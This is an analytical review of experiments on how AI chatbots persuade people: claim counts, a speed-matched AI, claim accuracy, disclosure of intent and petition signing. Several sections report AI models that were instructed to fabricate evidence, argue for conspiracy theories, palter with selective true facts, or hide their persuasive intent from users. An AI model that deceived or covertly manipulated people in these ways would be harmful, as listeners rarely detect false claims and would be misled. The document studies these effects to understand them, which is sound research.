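Before Study 2, the 43 returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. The tool also showed them how much each of their listeners' opinions had shifted.

The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made about 1.6 (54%) more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp [−0.5, 2.5], which could be due to chance. With the AI's effect estimated separately for each study, its lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 to 4.1 pp, but about half of that fall must come from a change in the AI's estimated effect.

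Coaching is a weak test of whether claims persuade. At the Science study's rate of 0.30 pp per claim, 1.6 more claims would add only 0.5 pp, and the interval includes both that value and zero. Every returning debater in Study 2 was coached, so the change in their results combines the effects of coaching, practice, and any differences between the two studies' listeners.

### An AI at human speed

In Study 1, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Study 2 randomly assigned some listeners to a constrained AI that sent messages of about 51 words after a wait of about 92 seconds.

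Software could set the wait directly, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The team therefore gave each model a new target every day:

target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words halfway through the study, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. Averaging 42 words for the rest of the study would bring its overall average to the debaters' average of 51. This method matches the average length, but individual messages can still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

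| Comparison in Study 2 | Difference in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI minus coached debaters | 4.1 [2.5, 5.7] |
| Unconstrained AI minus constrained AI | 4.2 [2.8, 5.5] |
| Constrained AI minus coached debaters | 0.0 [−1.7, 1.6] |

The computer assigned listeners to the two AIs at random, so the constraint caused the 4.2 pp loss. But the unconstrained AI's effect was nearly 14 pp, so the constrained AI was still about 70% as persuasive. High throughput can therefore explain the AI's lead over debaters even though it accounts for less than half of the AI's total effect.

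Conversations with the constrained AI were about as long as those with the unconstrained one (6.4 and 6.5 turns), so shorter conversations cannot explain the loss. The constrained AI tied with coached debaters but had about a third more turns in which to persuade, since the debaters averaged 4.7. The debaters' conversations may have been shorter because listeners enjoyed talking to the AI more, or because some debaters ran out of time, as the platform ended any conversation in which either side was inactive for four minutes.

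Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's rules may also have slowed the human persuaders. To keep out AI-generated text, the team disabled copying and pasting, so persuaders could not paste in prepared answers as they could in some other settings. They also could not type while waiting for a reply. The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, so much of their time may have gone on typing. A campaigner with a file of good answers could send many more words a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom listeners know and trust, and that spoken conversation differs from text in more than its pace.

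The AI also still had to follow the information prompt, which earlier work had found most effective when models could write at length. With only 51 words per message, another strategy might have worked better, so an AI free to change its approach might have lost less than 4.2 pp.

### How listeners rated the constrained AI

After the conversation, listeners rated their partner on seven items. The constraint lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much listeners had learned by about 11.8 points each. It also lowered ratings of feeling understood by 6.8 points and of enjoyment by 6.4, but raised ratings of how human the partner seemed by 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that the constraint mainly affected information rather than warmth or rapport.

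The pattern fits that reading, but the constraint also substantially lowered a rating that was not about information. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 points, more than half as much as learning did. Listeners may have liked the slow, terse partner less in general, which lowered every favourable rating by 6 or 7 points, while the loss of information lowered the two informational ratings by another 5. Some of the lost persuasion could then come from the general dislike.

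As in the Science study, people gave these ratings after any change of mind, so a less persuasive AI could get lower ratings for its arguments regardless of why it was less persuasive. The constrained AI also seemed more human. If people are more open to a partner who seems human, as in the experiment on health conspiracies, this partly offset the AI's loss of persuasiveness.

### Claims and the gap between AI and humans

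The constraint reduced the claim count from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 conditions in Studies 1 and 2, the logarithm of the claim count explained 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect. It also explained 89% among the human classes alone and 90% among the versions of the AI.

As with the strategies in the Science study, averaging makes the relationship look strong. The correlation for humans is also based on only four classes, and with so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time.

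Hackenburg and colleagues then regressed individual listeners' final attitudes on the logarithm of the claim count and on whether the persuader was human. If claims explain the AI's lead, humans and AI should be equally persuasive at the same claim count. When the analysis excluded the constrained AI, humans were 0.9 pp less persuasive than AI at the same claim count [−3.0, 1.1]. When it included the constrained AI, they were 1.4 pp more persuasive [−0.1, 3.0]. Neither difference is significant, and the team concludes that the results are consistent with claims accounting for much of the AI's advantage.

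That conclusion depends heavily on the regression's assumption of a logarithmic relationship, because debaters made only a few claims per conversation and the unconstrained AI made dozens, so few conversations allow a direct comparison at the same count. The regression's first interval also includes a remaining human deficit of 3.0 pp, more than half of the AI's lead over debaters. The claim count was not randomized within each type of persuader, so the regression is as open to confounding as a mediation model.

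Adding the constrained AI condition, the only one in which an AI made relatively few claims, moved the estimate by 2.3 pp in the humans' favour and changed its sign. This shift indicates that the constrained AI was less persuasive than the regression would otherwise predict from the number of claims it made.

### Diminishing returns

In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues found a slope of 0.30 pp per claim across strategies. At that rate, removing 25 claims would reduce persuasion by 7.5 pp, but the actual reduction was 4.2 pp, or 0.17 pp per claim. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the lower end of the interval for the slope (0.23) implies a reduction of 5.8 pp, which is above the upper end of the interval for the actual reduction (5.5 pp).

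Each additional claim may add less than the one before. A logarithmic curve has this property, since every doubling of the claim count adds the same amount. Fitted to the effect of the constraint, its slope is

4.2 / ln(37/12) = 4.2 / 1.13 ≈ 3.7 pp per log unit

or about 2.6 pp per doubling. On this curve, one more claim is worth about 0.31 pp when the AI has already made 12 and only 0.10 pp when it has made 37. The value at 12 claims is close to the Science study's slope, which came from strategies averaging about 1 to 22 claims.

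The two studies may also have counted claims differently. The Science study used GPT-4o to list claims, while the later study used an automated pipeline that extracted claims and then checked them by web search. If the newer pipeline splits sentences more finely and finds 1.8 claims where the older method found 1, the same effect would measure 0.30 pp per claim under the older method and 0.17 pp under the newer one, without any diminishing returns. A third explanation is that an AI that has to be brief can keep its best evidence, so the 25 missing claims may have been weaker than the 12 that remained.

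The eight strategy averages from the third Science study don't show whether the relationship is linear or logarithmic, because a straight line and a logarithmic curve each explain about 72% of the variance among them. The logarithmic slope is about 2.0 pp per log unit, which would predict a loss of 2.3 pp from the constraint. The actual loss falls between the predictions of the line and the curve.

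### Equal persuasion with unequal claims

If the 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3.0 claims per conversation before coaching to about 4.6 afterwards. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. As a sharper test, the next table compares this tie with the predictions of four rules in which persuasiveness depends only on the number of claims.

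| Value of claims | Predicted loss from 37 to 12 claims (pp) | Predicted lead of constrained AI over coached debaters (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 pp per claim (Science study) | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 pp per log unit (third Science study) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3.7 pp per log unit (fitted to the constraint) | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.17 pp per claim (fitted to the constraint) | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Observed | 4.2 [2.8, 5.5] | 0.0 [−1.7, 1.6] |

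The logarithmic curve that fits the loss under the constraint predicts that the constrained AI would beat the debaters by 3.6 pp, more than twice the upper end of the interval. No logarithmic slope fits both results comfortably, because the observed loss implies a slope of at least 2.5 pp per log unit and the tie with the debaters implies at most 1.7.

A constant effect of 0.17 pp per claim is consistent with both, but it cannot explain the differences between humans. Coached debaters were 5 pp more persuasive than random laypeople. Even if the laypeople had made no claims, the debaters' 4.6 claims would account for only 0.8 pp of that gap. For the number of claims to explain all the results, the first few claims would have to be very persuasive, the next seven barely persuasive, and the next 25 persuasive again.

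The claim counter may have undercounted the debaters' claims, because people write in fragments and allusions that software might not recognise as claims. For the 3.7 pp curve to be compatible with the tie, the debaters would need to have made at least 8 claims per conversation, and the counter would need to have missed about 40% of them while counting the AI's correctly. That is possible, but it would be a serious flaw and would also undermine the close fit across conditions.

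More likely, claims differ in value. Debaters may choose the fact that answers a listener's particular worry, or better explain why it matters. Alternatively, the constraint may have made the AI less persuasive in ways unrelated to claims. A line from the coached debaters to the unconstrained AI has a slope of about 2.0 pp per log unit, the same as in the third Science study. On that line, the drop from 37 to 12 claims accounts for about 2.2 of the lost 4.2 pp, leaving 2.0 pp for delay, brevity and everything else the constraint changed. This split is only illustrative, because it assumes that debaters and AI would be equally persuasive with the same number of claims.

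### Words, waiting and claims

The tie is more consistent with the total amount of text than with the number of claims. Multiplying average message length by the average number of turns gives a rough word count for each kind of conversation.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Turns | Words per conversation | Claims | Words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | 6.5 | about 1,900 | about 37 | about 52 |
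| Constrained AI | about 51 | 6.4 | about 330 | about 12 | about 27 |
| Coached debaters | about 61 | 4.7 | about 290 | about 4.6 | about 63 |

The constrained AI and the debaters wrote nearly the same amount and were equally persuasive, while the unconstrained AI wrote about six times as much and was more persuasive. Three conditions are far too few to establish that words matter more than claims, particularly as the AI and the debaters differed in many other ways. But the tie is evidence for throughput rather than for claims specifically, because the team matched throughput but not claims.

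The last column suggests how both could matter. The constraint removed 83% of the AI's words but only about two thirds of its claims, leaving about half as much text per claim. If a fact persuades only when its relevance is explained, 12 bare claims might persuade no more than 5 that a debater explains well.

Other studies provide only limited evidence about length. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), capping the length of persuasive messages made them less effective, especially on questions with objective answers, but the listeners were language models, which do not get bored or skim. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studied people, and varied how warm an AI's answers were and how closely they related to the user's context. Neither length nor readability predicted how much people's confidence changed. However, both features shifted with the experimental conditions, so adjusting for them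 could not separate their effects from those of the conditions. Any further test of length in that study had to compare people within a condition. Correlations of up to 0.18 were not significant in those comparisons, so a modest effect remains possible.

The delay could affect persuasion on its own. It didn't shorten conversations, so it can't have reduced the number of claims that way. But a listener who waits 92 seconds for each short message may lose interest or lose track of the argument. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), where one model produced all the replies, moderate delays could make answers seem more thoughtful, but 20-second waits did not, and they frustrated some users. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that delays affected users' trust and their willingness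 to continue.

Neither study measured persuasion, and their users knew they were dealing with a machine. Someone who thinks a person is typing may find a 90-second wait normal. The constrained AI seemed more human, and its listeners stayed for as many turns as the unconstrained AI's, so the wait may have done less damage than those studies suggest. The wait could also have given listeners time to think of objections, which would make the AI less persuasive even if the wait didn't annoy them.

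Two more conditions would separate most of these effects. An AI that sent full-length messages after 92 seconds would isolate the effect of the delay, and one that sent full-length messages immediately but made only 12 claims would isolate the effect of the number of claims. If attitudes varied as much as in the Science study, each condition would need about 1,000 conversations, roughly as many as each human class contributed to the contest, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 pp.

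The second condition is harder to design because the AI must fill the space left by the missing claims with something else. Repetition would probably make the AI tedious, and stories would introduce another variable. Researchers could run one version that explains the same 12 claims at greater length and another that adds moral or personal arguments. The opposite combination, 37 claims in messages of human length, is barely possible because 330 words would leave about nine words per claim.

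## Evidence on why more claims persuade and whether they must be true

Making more claims could make an AI more persuasive in several ways. If listeners weigh each claim as evidence, weak or irrelevant claims should have little effect, but if they mainly notice the number of claims, almost any claim would help. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the data from the contest over British policy proposals cannot separate these explanations. Other experiments help somewhat to distinguish them, and several also tested whether the claims have to be true.

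### Four accounts of quantity

| Account | Why more claims would persuade | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Each claim gives the listener another reason to agree | Strong claims persuade more than weak ones, and repetition adds little |
| Fit | People respond to different points, and more claims give a better chance of making the right one | An AI that knows what a listener cares about needs fewer claims |
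| Cue | Listeners treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case | Weak claims also work, mainly on people who are not thinking hard, and the effect fades quickly |
| Counterargument | Long, fast messages leave listeners little chance to think of objections | The same claims persuade less when they arrive slowly or the listener is on guard, and the effect fades quickly |

Under the fit account, if each claim independently has a probability p of winning over a particular listener, then n claims succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, 12 claims would win over 46% of listeners and 37 claims would win over 85%, so roughly tripling the number of claims less than doubles the effect. The evidence account can also produce diminishing returns, because later claims tend to overlap with earlier ones, so the shape of the curve can't be used to tell which account is right.

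The cue account comes from research on how carefully people think about messages. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a new university exam. Students the exam would not affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Additional weak arguments did not increase agreement among students who expected to sit the exam. Someone paid to discuss a randomly chosen policy could resemble either group.

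### Fit, cues and length

In the Science study, giving the AI information about a listener's reasons in advance made it only 0.43 pp more persuasive. The gain should have been much larger if more claims persuade mainly because they are more likely to fit the listener's reasons. However, the AI could also learn these reasons during the chat, which may have made the advance information less useful.

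*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an AI needs to work out what a listener knows and wants to persuade them. In the study's game, a persuader argued for one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. Two of the facts would lead a rational listener to pick the persuader's proposal, but the full set would lead them to pick a different one. Against a software listener, OpenAI's o3 model did very well when it could see the listener's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to discover them by asking. Yet with human listeners, o3 outperformed human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the listener's knowledge and values.

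An AI can apparently persuade people without first finding out what they think. The fit account could still hold if the AI sometimes makes the right claim for a person by chance. Making more claims would then help because the AI can't reliably choose the right one. But o3 may instead have succeeded through rhetoric that works on most people, in which case fit mattered little.

Conversations about conspiracy theories provide a different test, because the AI starts with the person's own reasons for the belief. In one version in *Just the facts*, instructing the AI to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies. A second experiment replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant. Neither change substantially weakened the effect on belief. The fit account predicts this, since an AI that knows which points to answer can say less. The result is harder to explain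 with the counterargument account, in which shorter messages should give people more room to object. However, halving the replies was a milder limit than the one in the contest, which cut the AI's words by 83% and added a long wait.

Length alone also explains the contest data poorly. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and words into the same model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. If long messages worked only by crowding out objections, word count should have predicted persuasion at least as well. However, the comparison is correlational, and claims may also crowd out objections, since a listener may find ten dense claims harder to dispute than ten sentences of padding.

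Some evidence about who is most persuadable fits the cue account. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions with an AI adviser that could argue for right or wrong answers. Of the traits in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, low need for cognition (little enjoyment of effortful thinking) was most clearly linked to being persuaded. But such people may be easier to persuade by any means, so the link does not show that they responded to the number of claims.

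Other differences between listeners don't settle why more claims persuade either. The AI's lead over human persuaders in the contest was 7.0 pp among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. People who know less have more to learn from each claim, fewer objections ready and more reason to rely on cues, and any of these could explain the larger lead. The lead was also larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal (8.7 pp, against 3.7 pp among those who started out more favourable). This could be because they have more objections for a fast AI to crowd out or because they have more room to move on the scale.

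### How long the effects last

The cue and counterargument accounts both imply that people change their minds without much scrutiny. Earlier research suggests that such changes do not last as long. If the AI's advantage came from overwhelming its listeners, its effects should fade faster than those of the slower human persuaders.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the contest's listeners again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. All had held their conversation at least five months earlier, and half at least ten months earlier. The table compares the results with the one-month follow-up in the Science study.

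| Persuader | Delay | Effect at first (pp) | Effect later (pp) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation | One month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o, 200-word message | One month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 49% |
| AI in the contest | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 [0.4, 3.3] | 14% |
| Humans in the contest | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 [−1.1, 1.9] | 5% |

The AI remained 1.5 pp [0.5, 2.4] more persuasive than the humans, and it kept at least as large a share of its original effect as they did. Hackenburg and colleagues note that one would not expect this if listeners had evaluated the AI's claims less thoroughly than the humans' claims.

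The result is weaker evidence against the two accounts than it first appears. The intervals are compatible with the humans having kept 0% to 26% of their effect and the AI 3% to 26%. If the humans had kept the same 14% as the AI, their remaining effect would have been about 1 percentage point, well within their interval. The AI's effect could even have faded somewhat faster than the humans'. The follow-up also came too late to show whether the two effects declined at different speeds in the first few weeks.

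The one-month figures point slightly the other way. The conversation, which gave people more text and probably more claims, kept a smaller share of its effect than the short message did. These estimates are imprecise too, and another set of conversations from the same study, with GPT-4o, kept 42% of their effect. But in the conspiracy experiments, the reduction in belief lasted at least two months. People may remember a rebuttal of their own reason for a belief more easily than a dozen statistics about a policy, and views on policy are also more exposed to news and other people's arguments.

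The effects that remained months later make it less likely that people were merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so.

### Accuracy in the Science study

In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In a sample of 198 messages, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. However, several changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

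| Change to the AI | Change in persuasion (pp) | Change in the share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model in the open Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning of the open Llama models | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Instruction to fabricate, largest Llama model | −0.73 | −2.51 |

Asking for facts similarly reduced accuracy. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5 in the second study, accuracy was 56% under the information prompt and 70% under the others. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of those it can recall reliably and start making claims that are less likely to be true.

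The most persuasive conversations contained more false claims, but also more true ones. The 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion had about 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, which works out to roughly 15 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims. The average conversation had about 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or roughly 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate. The additional accurate claims could therefore have produced the whole gain in persuasion.

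Two further tests led Hackenburg and colleagues to favour the view that the falsehoods were a byproduct of persuasion rather than a cause of it. Instructing the AI to fabricate did not make it significantly more persuasive (p = 0.157). In a regression across all the randomised conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive once the team adjusted for the total number of claims.

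The instruction to fabricate is a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points (pp), or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. If a false claim persuaded twice as well as a true one, at 0.60 pp instead of 0.30, the instruction would have increased persuasion by only 0.15 pp. The published p-value implies an interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 pp for the instruction's effect, so the study could easily have missed a gain of that size.

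More recent results suggest that making more claims need not reduce accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave the same information prompt to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. It made 2.0 claims per message, almost three times the Science study's average of 0.7, and 95.7% of them were accurate by the same scoring method. The newer study covered only some of the Science study's issues and checked claims more than a year later, but its model still made many claims with few errors.

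### Byproduct and irrelevance

Saying that falsehood is a byproduct means that the more persuasive AIs were less accurate because they made more claims, which led to more errors. This is different from saying that truth is irrelevant, which means that listeners would be just as persuaded if the AI replaced a true claim with a false one.

Suppose each true claim adds t points to a listener's attitude and each false claim adds f. With A true claims, F false claims and N claims in total,

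persuasion = tA + fF = tN + (f − t)F

A regression that holds the total constant estimates f − t. The table shows three values of f, with t fixed at 0.30 pp.

| Value of a false claim | Regression coefficient on false claims, total held constant | Adding 5 false claims to 10 true ones | Replacing 5 of 10 true claims with false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pp | −0.30 | No change | −1.5 pp |
| 0.30 pp | 0 | +1.5 pp | No change |
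| 0.50 pp | +0.20 | +2.5 pp | +1.0 pp |

The Science study found no significant positive coefficient, which is evidence against false claims being especially persuasive. This result does not show whether false claims have no persuasive effect or persuade as well as true ones. In either case, falsehood could be a byproduct of making more claims. But a dishonest persuader would gain nothing by inventing evidence if false claims have no effect, whereas inventing it would be an easy way to add persuasive claims if they work as well as true ones.

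The contest provides some evidence that false claims persuade. Across its 13 conditions, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If inaccurate claims did not persuade, excluding them should have improved the prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

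Measurement error could produce part of this pattern. To count accurate claims, software must find each claim and then judge its accuracy, so this count is noisier than the count of all claims, and noise weakens a prediction. Some of the claims rated inaccurate may also not be false. Of the 545 such claims in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 284 scored exactly 50, which suggests that the software could neither confirm nor refute them. If many of these claims are true but unverified, that would help explain why claims rated inaccurate persuade as well as the rest.

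Listeners in the contest seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Hardly anyone can check a statistic about housing or benefits in the middle of a conversation. Whichever of the four accounts is right, a listener has no reason to discount a false claim that is specific and plausible.

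### Arguing for conspiracy theories

An honest persuader can find plenty of true claims for either side of most policy issues, but it is harder to find them for a false conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to an AI that argued for or against it.

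| AI | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 [12.2, 15.1] | 12.1 [10.1, 14.1] |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 [10.3, 13.4] | 12.9 [10.8, 15.0] |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 [2.5, 6.6] | 11.0 [8.7, 13.3] |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was on average about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, although fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. However, 16% of people in the first experiment moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Claude's success with wrong quiz answers had already shown that an AI can mislead people, but a conspiracy theory is a belief people may hold for years.

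In each of the first two experiments, people who talked to the AI that supported the theory rated its arguments higher and reported learning more new information than people who talked to the AI that argued against it. But when all four experiments were analyzed together, using only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the AI that argued against the theory got better ratings. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that people prefer false claims, though they are consistent with the contest's finding that listeners rarely notice false claims.

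Instructing the AI to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two thirds but hardly changed its ability to refute them. Clearly false claims accounted for 22.8% of the AI's case for the theories without the instruction and 5.9% with it. The average number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 without the instruction and 12.0 with it), although these counts combine arguments for and against the theories.

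The loss has two sources. In about 15% of the conversations in which it should have promoted a theory, the AI did not, and it often argued against the theory while presenting accurate information. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the AI tried to persuade people with accurate claims but had only 64% of the standard AI's effect. Each source accounts for roughly half of the total loss. The samples being compared were recruited separately, but the difference is much larger than the variation between the first two experiments.

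False claims therefore helped persuade people here, though they did not appear to on policy issues. This is probably because an honest advocate has fewer good arguments to choose from when the facts mostly support the other side. Truth can affect persuasion even if listeners can't detect falsehoods, because it limits what an honest persuader can say.

Restricting an AI to accurate claims does not completely prevent it from persuading people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues describe how the AI misled people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts or leaving out context, which philosophers call paltering. In the standard GPT-4o experiment, in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, it still raised belief in the theory it promoted by 11.5 points.

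Making up more evidence doesn't always seem to make a model more persuasive. The fourth experiment allowed newer models to make up evidence. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16.1 points, and 89% of its claims for them were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, with 41% of its claims false. Grok 4 came between them on both measures. These three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish a trend. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

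People did respond to falsehood once someone pointed it out. After the first experiment, the AI told the people it had misled what it had done and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. The share rose by at most 8.8 points when the AI argued for one, and that rise could be due to chance. People seem to care whether a claim is true, but they usually can't tell during the conversation.

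### The same chatbot with its purpose disclosed

An experiment can test whether reception matters apart from content by keeping the AI's claims the same and changing only how people receive them. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 British adults to talk to the GPT-5.6 Terra chatbot on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". They chose 60 policies on which the Science study had found relatively large effects.

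A computer randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group received no notice. The second saw a label stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third saw the same label, learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to tell them so, and could read those instructions. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent |
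|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Claims per conversation | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Accurate claims | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| People who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The label alone made no detectable difference, probably because 98% of people without it already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the intent as well reduced the change in attitude by 6.8 points [4.4, 9.3] compared with the label alone. All the groups had a persuasive conversation, so the first row shows the change from before to after the conversation, not the effect compared with a neutral control group. The differences between groups are still causal.

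The group that changed its mind least heard slightly more claims than the others, and the claims were about equally accurate. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, the extra half a claim should have added less than 0.2 percentage points. People who knew the chatbot's purpose wrote more messages and objected more often, so the chatbot had more to answer, but this difference in content is unlikely to have halved the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore provide good evidence that how much a set of claims persuades depends on what the listener knows about their source.

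The counterargument account predicts this result. People who knew the intent reported arguing back more in their heads, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. But they answered that question after reporting their attitude, and someone who has resisted persuasion may remember more objections. People who knew the intent also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, so distrust could have caused the result without any counterargument.

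The evidence account can also explain the result. A source that is trying to win support has probably left out whatever doesn't help its case, so a careful listener should give its claims less weight than the same claims from a neutral source. The notice also revealed the intent, the method and the instruction to conceal the intent all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. After a warning that the chatbot would try to change their minds, some people may have been reluctant to admit that it had.

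*Just the facts* found no such drop when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Chance could explain this but probably doesn't, because the researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a halved effect, although the warned group ended up somewhat smaller than planned. The warnings also differed, since the one about conspiracy theories did not reveal an instruction to hide anything and the AI did not represent a campaign. The subject may matter too. When an AI explains why a particular piece of evidence for a conspiracy is wrong, people can judge the explanation on its merits, whatever the AI's motive. It is easier to suspect that someone has picked the facts in a list supporting a policy, even if they are all true.

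## Evidence from petitions and donations

Most of the evidence that factual claims persuade comes from people marking a position on a scale. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, argue that changing behaviour is a different process from changing attitudes, partly because actions usually have consequences and answers in an anonymous survey often do not. If facts change attitudes and changed attitudes lead to action, an AI that uses more facts should also collect more signatures and donations. The book-choice experiment also measured an action, but its mediation models did not include factual claims.

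### Two experiments with real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and child poverty. An AI then tried to persuade them to sign it, in a conversation that averaged about five turns and seven minutes, while the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked to sign.

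In the 2025 experiment (8,000 responses), the AI was instructed to present facts about the issue, present facts about the organisation behind the petition, or follow a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. In the 2026 experiment (9,950 responses), it followed one of eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants.

| Effect against control | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
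| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 pp | |

Participants in the 2025 experiment could also click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. The AI increased the average by 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer significant when the analysis excluded the petition on child poverty.

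Both experiments included the prompt for facts about the issue, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 pp in the first to 16.2 pp in the second. Newer models, two new petitions, different participants or chance must explain that increase, so the larger rise from 12.8 to 19.7 pp does not show that strategies designed for action work better.

### Attitude effects and signing effects

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these effects across the 15 conditions of the 2025 experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and the eight strategies of the 2026 experiment. They also asked participants how much they had learned. The intervals in the table can be calculated from the published correlations and the number of conditions.

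| Correlation across conditions | 2025, 15 conditions | 2026, 8 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support for the petition, and effect on signing | 0.05 [−0.47, 0.55] | 0.18 [−0.60, 0.79] |
| Learning, and effect on support | 0.87 [0.65, 0.96] | 0.85 [0.36, 0.97] |
| Learning, and effect on signing | −0.15 [−0.61, 0.39] | −0.16 [−0.78, 0.61] |

The information prompt also affected attitudes and signing differently. Hackenburg and colleagues had found it the best strategy for changing attitudes in the Science study, and in the 2025 petition experiment it again raised support more than the random prompts did (0.20 standard deviations against 0.07). But it increased signing no more than they did (about 12 percentage points against 13). In the 2026 experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the weakest for signing, at 16.2 points. The most effective strategy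 for signing, at 23.7 points, let the AI choose among all the others. Helping people plan when and how to act came next, at 21.2 points, followed by asking for gradually larger commitments, at 20.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives attitude change but not behaviour. The analyses behind this conclusion were exploratory in 2025 but preregistered in 2026, so the team chose them before seeing the second set of results. Still, the information prompt raised signing by more than two thirds as much as the best strategy did. The experiments provide evidence that additional facts did not increase signing more than other approaches did. They don't show that an AI could have collected those signatures without facts, because no condition removed them.

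### How much the correlations can show

The intervals for the correlation between attitude and signing effects are very wide. The results from the eight strategies are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to one of 0.79, which is about as high as the Science study's correlation between claims and attitudes. Even with every effect measured perfectly, researchers would need about 29 conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

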